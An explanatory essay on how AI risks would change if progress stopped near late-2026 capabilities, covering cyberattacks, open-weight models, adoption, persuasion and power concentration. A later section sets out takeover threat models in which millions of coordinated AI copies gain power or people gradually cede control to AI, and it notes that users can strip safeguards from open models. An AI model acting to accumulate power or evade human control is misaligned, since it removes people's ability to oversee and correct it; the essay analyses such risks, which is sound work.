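More people would get access as open-weight models caught up with closed ones. Anyone can download and run open-weight models, so their developers can't monitor how people use them or withdraw them later, and users can often remove the safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open model of June 2026, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. With the same delay, anyone could download the equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra by the summer of 2027. It might take longer, because UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment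 of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a newer open model, was still well below the best closed ones. But if the best models stopped improving, open models would presumably catch up completely eventually, and defenders would lose the head start they have now.

Attacks would also get cheaper. AISI paid $12.50 per task to run Claude Opus 4.5 on tasks that it and DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model, always solved. At list prices, DeepSeek V4-Pro would have cost $0.28 per task. If costs keep falling at the rate Epoch AI estimates, the $168 run on Zero Energy would cost between $2 and $7 after two years. Models can become cheaper without becoming more capable, so a ceiling on ability wouldn't necessarily stop costs from falling. A shortage of chips or money might slow the decline.

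Better tools can also improve the same model's results, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. AISI thinks better software around the models, larger budgets or a person steering them could improve their results on Zero Energy. ARTEX is an early example of such software, and its developers can keep improving it even if the models stop improving.

Defenders would also benefit from a ceiling, because they would know what they had to defend against. Software companies could run the strongest models on their own code before releasing it. If the models never improved, they would eventually find every flaw they could in any program that didn't change. If attempts rose tenfold, defenders would have to cut the success rate to a tenth, say from 5% to 0.5%, to keep total harm constant. That is ambitious but not absurd for organisations that follow Haigh's advice to take steps such as fixing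 flaws within hours and isolating compromised systems. He accepts that none of this advice is new, which suggests many organisations will be slow to take it.

Harm from cyberattacks would probably rise for a few years after AI reaches a ceiling and then fall, at least for organisations that keep their systems up to date. The outlook for biological risks is less hopeful, because nobody can protect a population against a new virus as quickly as a company can update its software.

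### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think slow adoption limits how much harm AI can do and how quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing better AI methods from building useful products and from getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Adoption is usually the slowest step. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and working methods around it. Hospitals, banks and other organisations where mistakes can do serious harm will be particularly slow to hand over important decisions, which gives society time to find problems and write rules.

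Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what an AI can do from how much power people give it. They would put most defences against misuse outside the model. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email can't detect whether the email is for marketing or fraud, but an email filter can check the sender and the link.

If they are right, a ceiling matters less than either optimists or pessimists suppose, because most of the effects of existing AI are still to come. If employers use AI for a fifth of the work it could do and gradually raise that to four-fifths, the amount of work affected quadruples without any new model. Job losses could therefore continue for many years after progress stopped, though a slow change gives people more time to retrain or retire.

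The weak point in this argument is that attackers can adopt technology faster than hospitals. A criminal can use ARTEX the day it appears, without a committee's approval, while a hospital may take years to replace an old system. Slow adoption then protects the hospital from its own AI but leaves it more exposed to AI used by attackers.

The persuasion results also partly test the view. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI has since beaten trained people at changing opinions and raising money. But giving some of a £1 bonus to charity barely goes against a person's interests, so their prediction could still hold.

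Slow adoption offers less protection against concentration of power, since people who already have power can be quick to use a tool that helps them keep it. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuasive AI could favour whoever can afford the best systems, or the companies that build them and decide which positions their models will argue for. A ceiling would weaken the companies' advantage as open models caught up. Wide access to those models would help small campaigns and charities, but also fraudsters. It would do little against a government that already controls the police and the media and can now use AI to read everyone's messages cheaply.

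### Many copies of a roughly human-level system

Before Cappelen and colleagues warned about millions of roughly human-level AIs, Holden Karnofsky made a similar argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He estimated that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. For example, if training took 10³⁰ operations and each copy needed 10¹⁴ operations per second, the number would be about 320 million. The copies could work day and night and coordinate, so if they shared goals, they could gain a great deal of power even if no single copy were a genius.

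Karnofsky assumed that the AI would match people at everything important, but late-2026 systems don't. More copies can make up for unreliability, as with the ten attempts on The Last Ones, but they can't supply an ability that every copy lacks. GPT-5.6 Sol failed at Zero Energy every time, and running it a thousand more times might not have helped. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so if late-2026 systems are bad at judging long-term plans, a million copies may all choose the same bad plan.

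A takeover by systems below the ceiling acting alone seems very unlikely in the next few years. It is harder to rule out over several decades, because people might gradually put AI in charge of much of the economy and the armed forces, and the systems would then have power without seizing it. Slow adoption would delay this and give people chances to reverse it. A small group of people could also use millions of obedient agents to take power, supplying the judgment that the systems lack. This would require less capable AI than a takeover by the AI itself.

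Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argued that takeover was remote and that people should deal with more urgent harms first. It based this partly on claims that progress had slowed and that AI agents were far from doing research at the level of a human technician. That part of the argument hasn't held up, since agents have done all the engineering in research projects. But dealing with more urgent harms first would make good sense if progress stopped at the late-2026 level, at least until a replacement approach looked close.

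### What a proof of the ceiling would change

Nobody knows whether progress will stop near this level. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, considers a wide range of paths to 2030 plausible. Progress could slow or level off, perhaps because data or energy runs short. It could continue at its recent rate, or it could accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research. Since the report came out in February, METR's November findings at Anthropic have made the fastest path look more likely.

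Proof that the current approach could go no further would lower a risk estimate by at most the share that depends on better models. If 20% of the damage expected from AI-assisted cyberattacks by 2030 depends on better models, that estimate would fall by at most a fifth, which is less than the uncertainty in any such estimate. Estimates of the risks from persuasion and from ordinary accidents with agents would also barely change, and the same is probably true of job losses over the next few years. The estimated probability that AI will soon do nearly all work would fall much further.

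If 2026 models already give novices substantial help, the proof would do little to change the estimate for biological misuse. If they don't, it would remove much of the expected increase. Biosecurity officials would probably learn more from a new laboratory trial than from the proof.

The estimated risk of takeover would fall the most. It would fall much less in a forecast to 2070 than in one to 2030, because a replacement approach could bring the danger back in the additional time.
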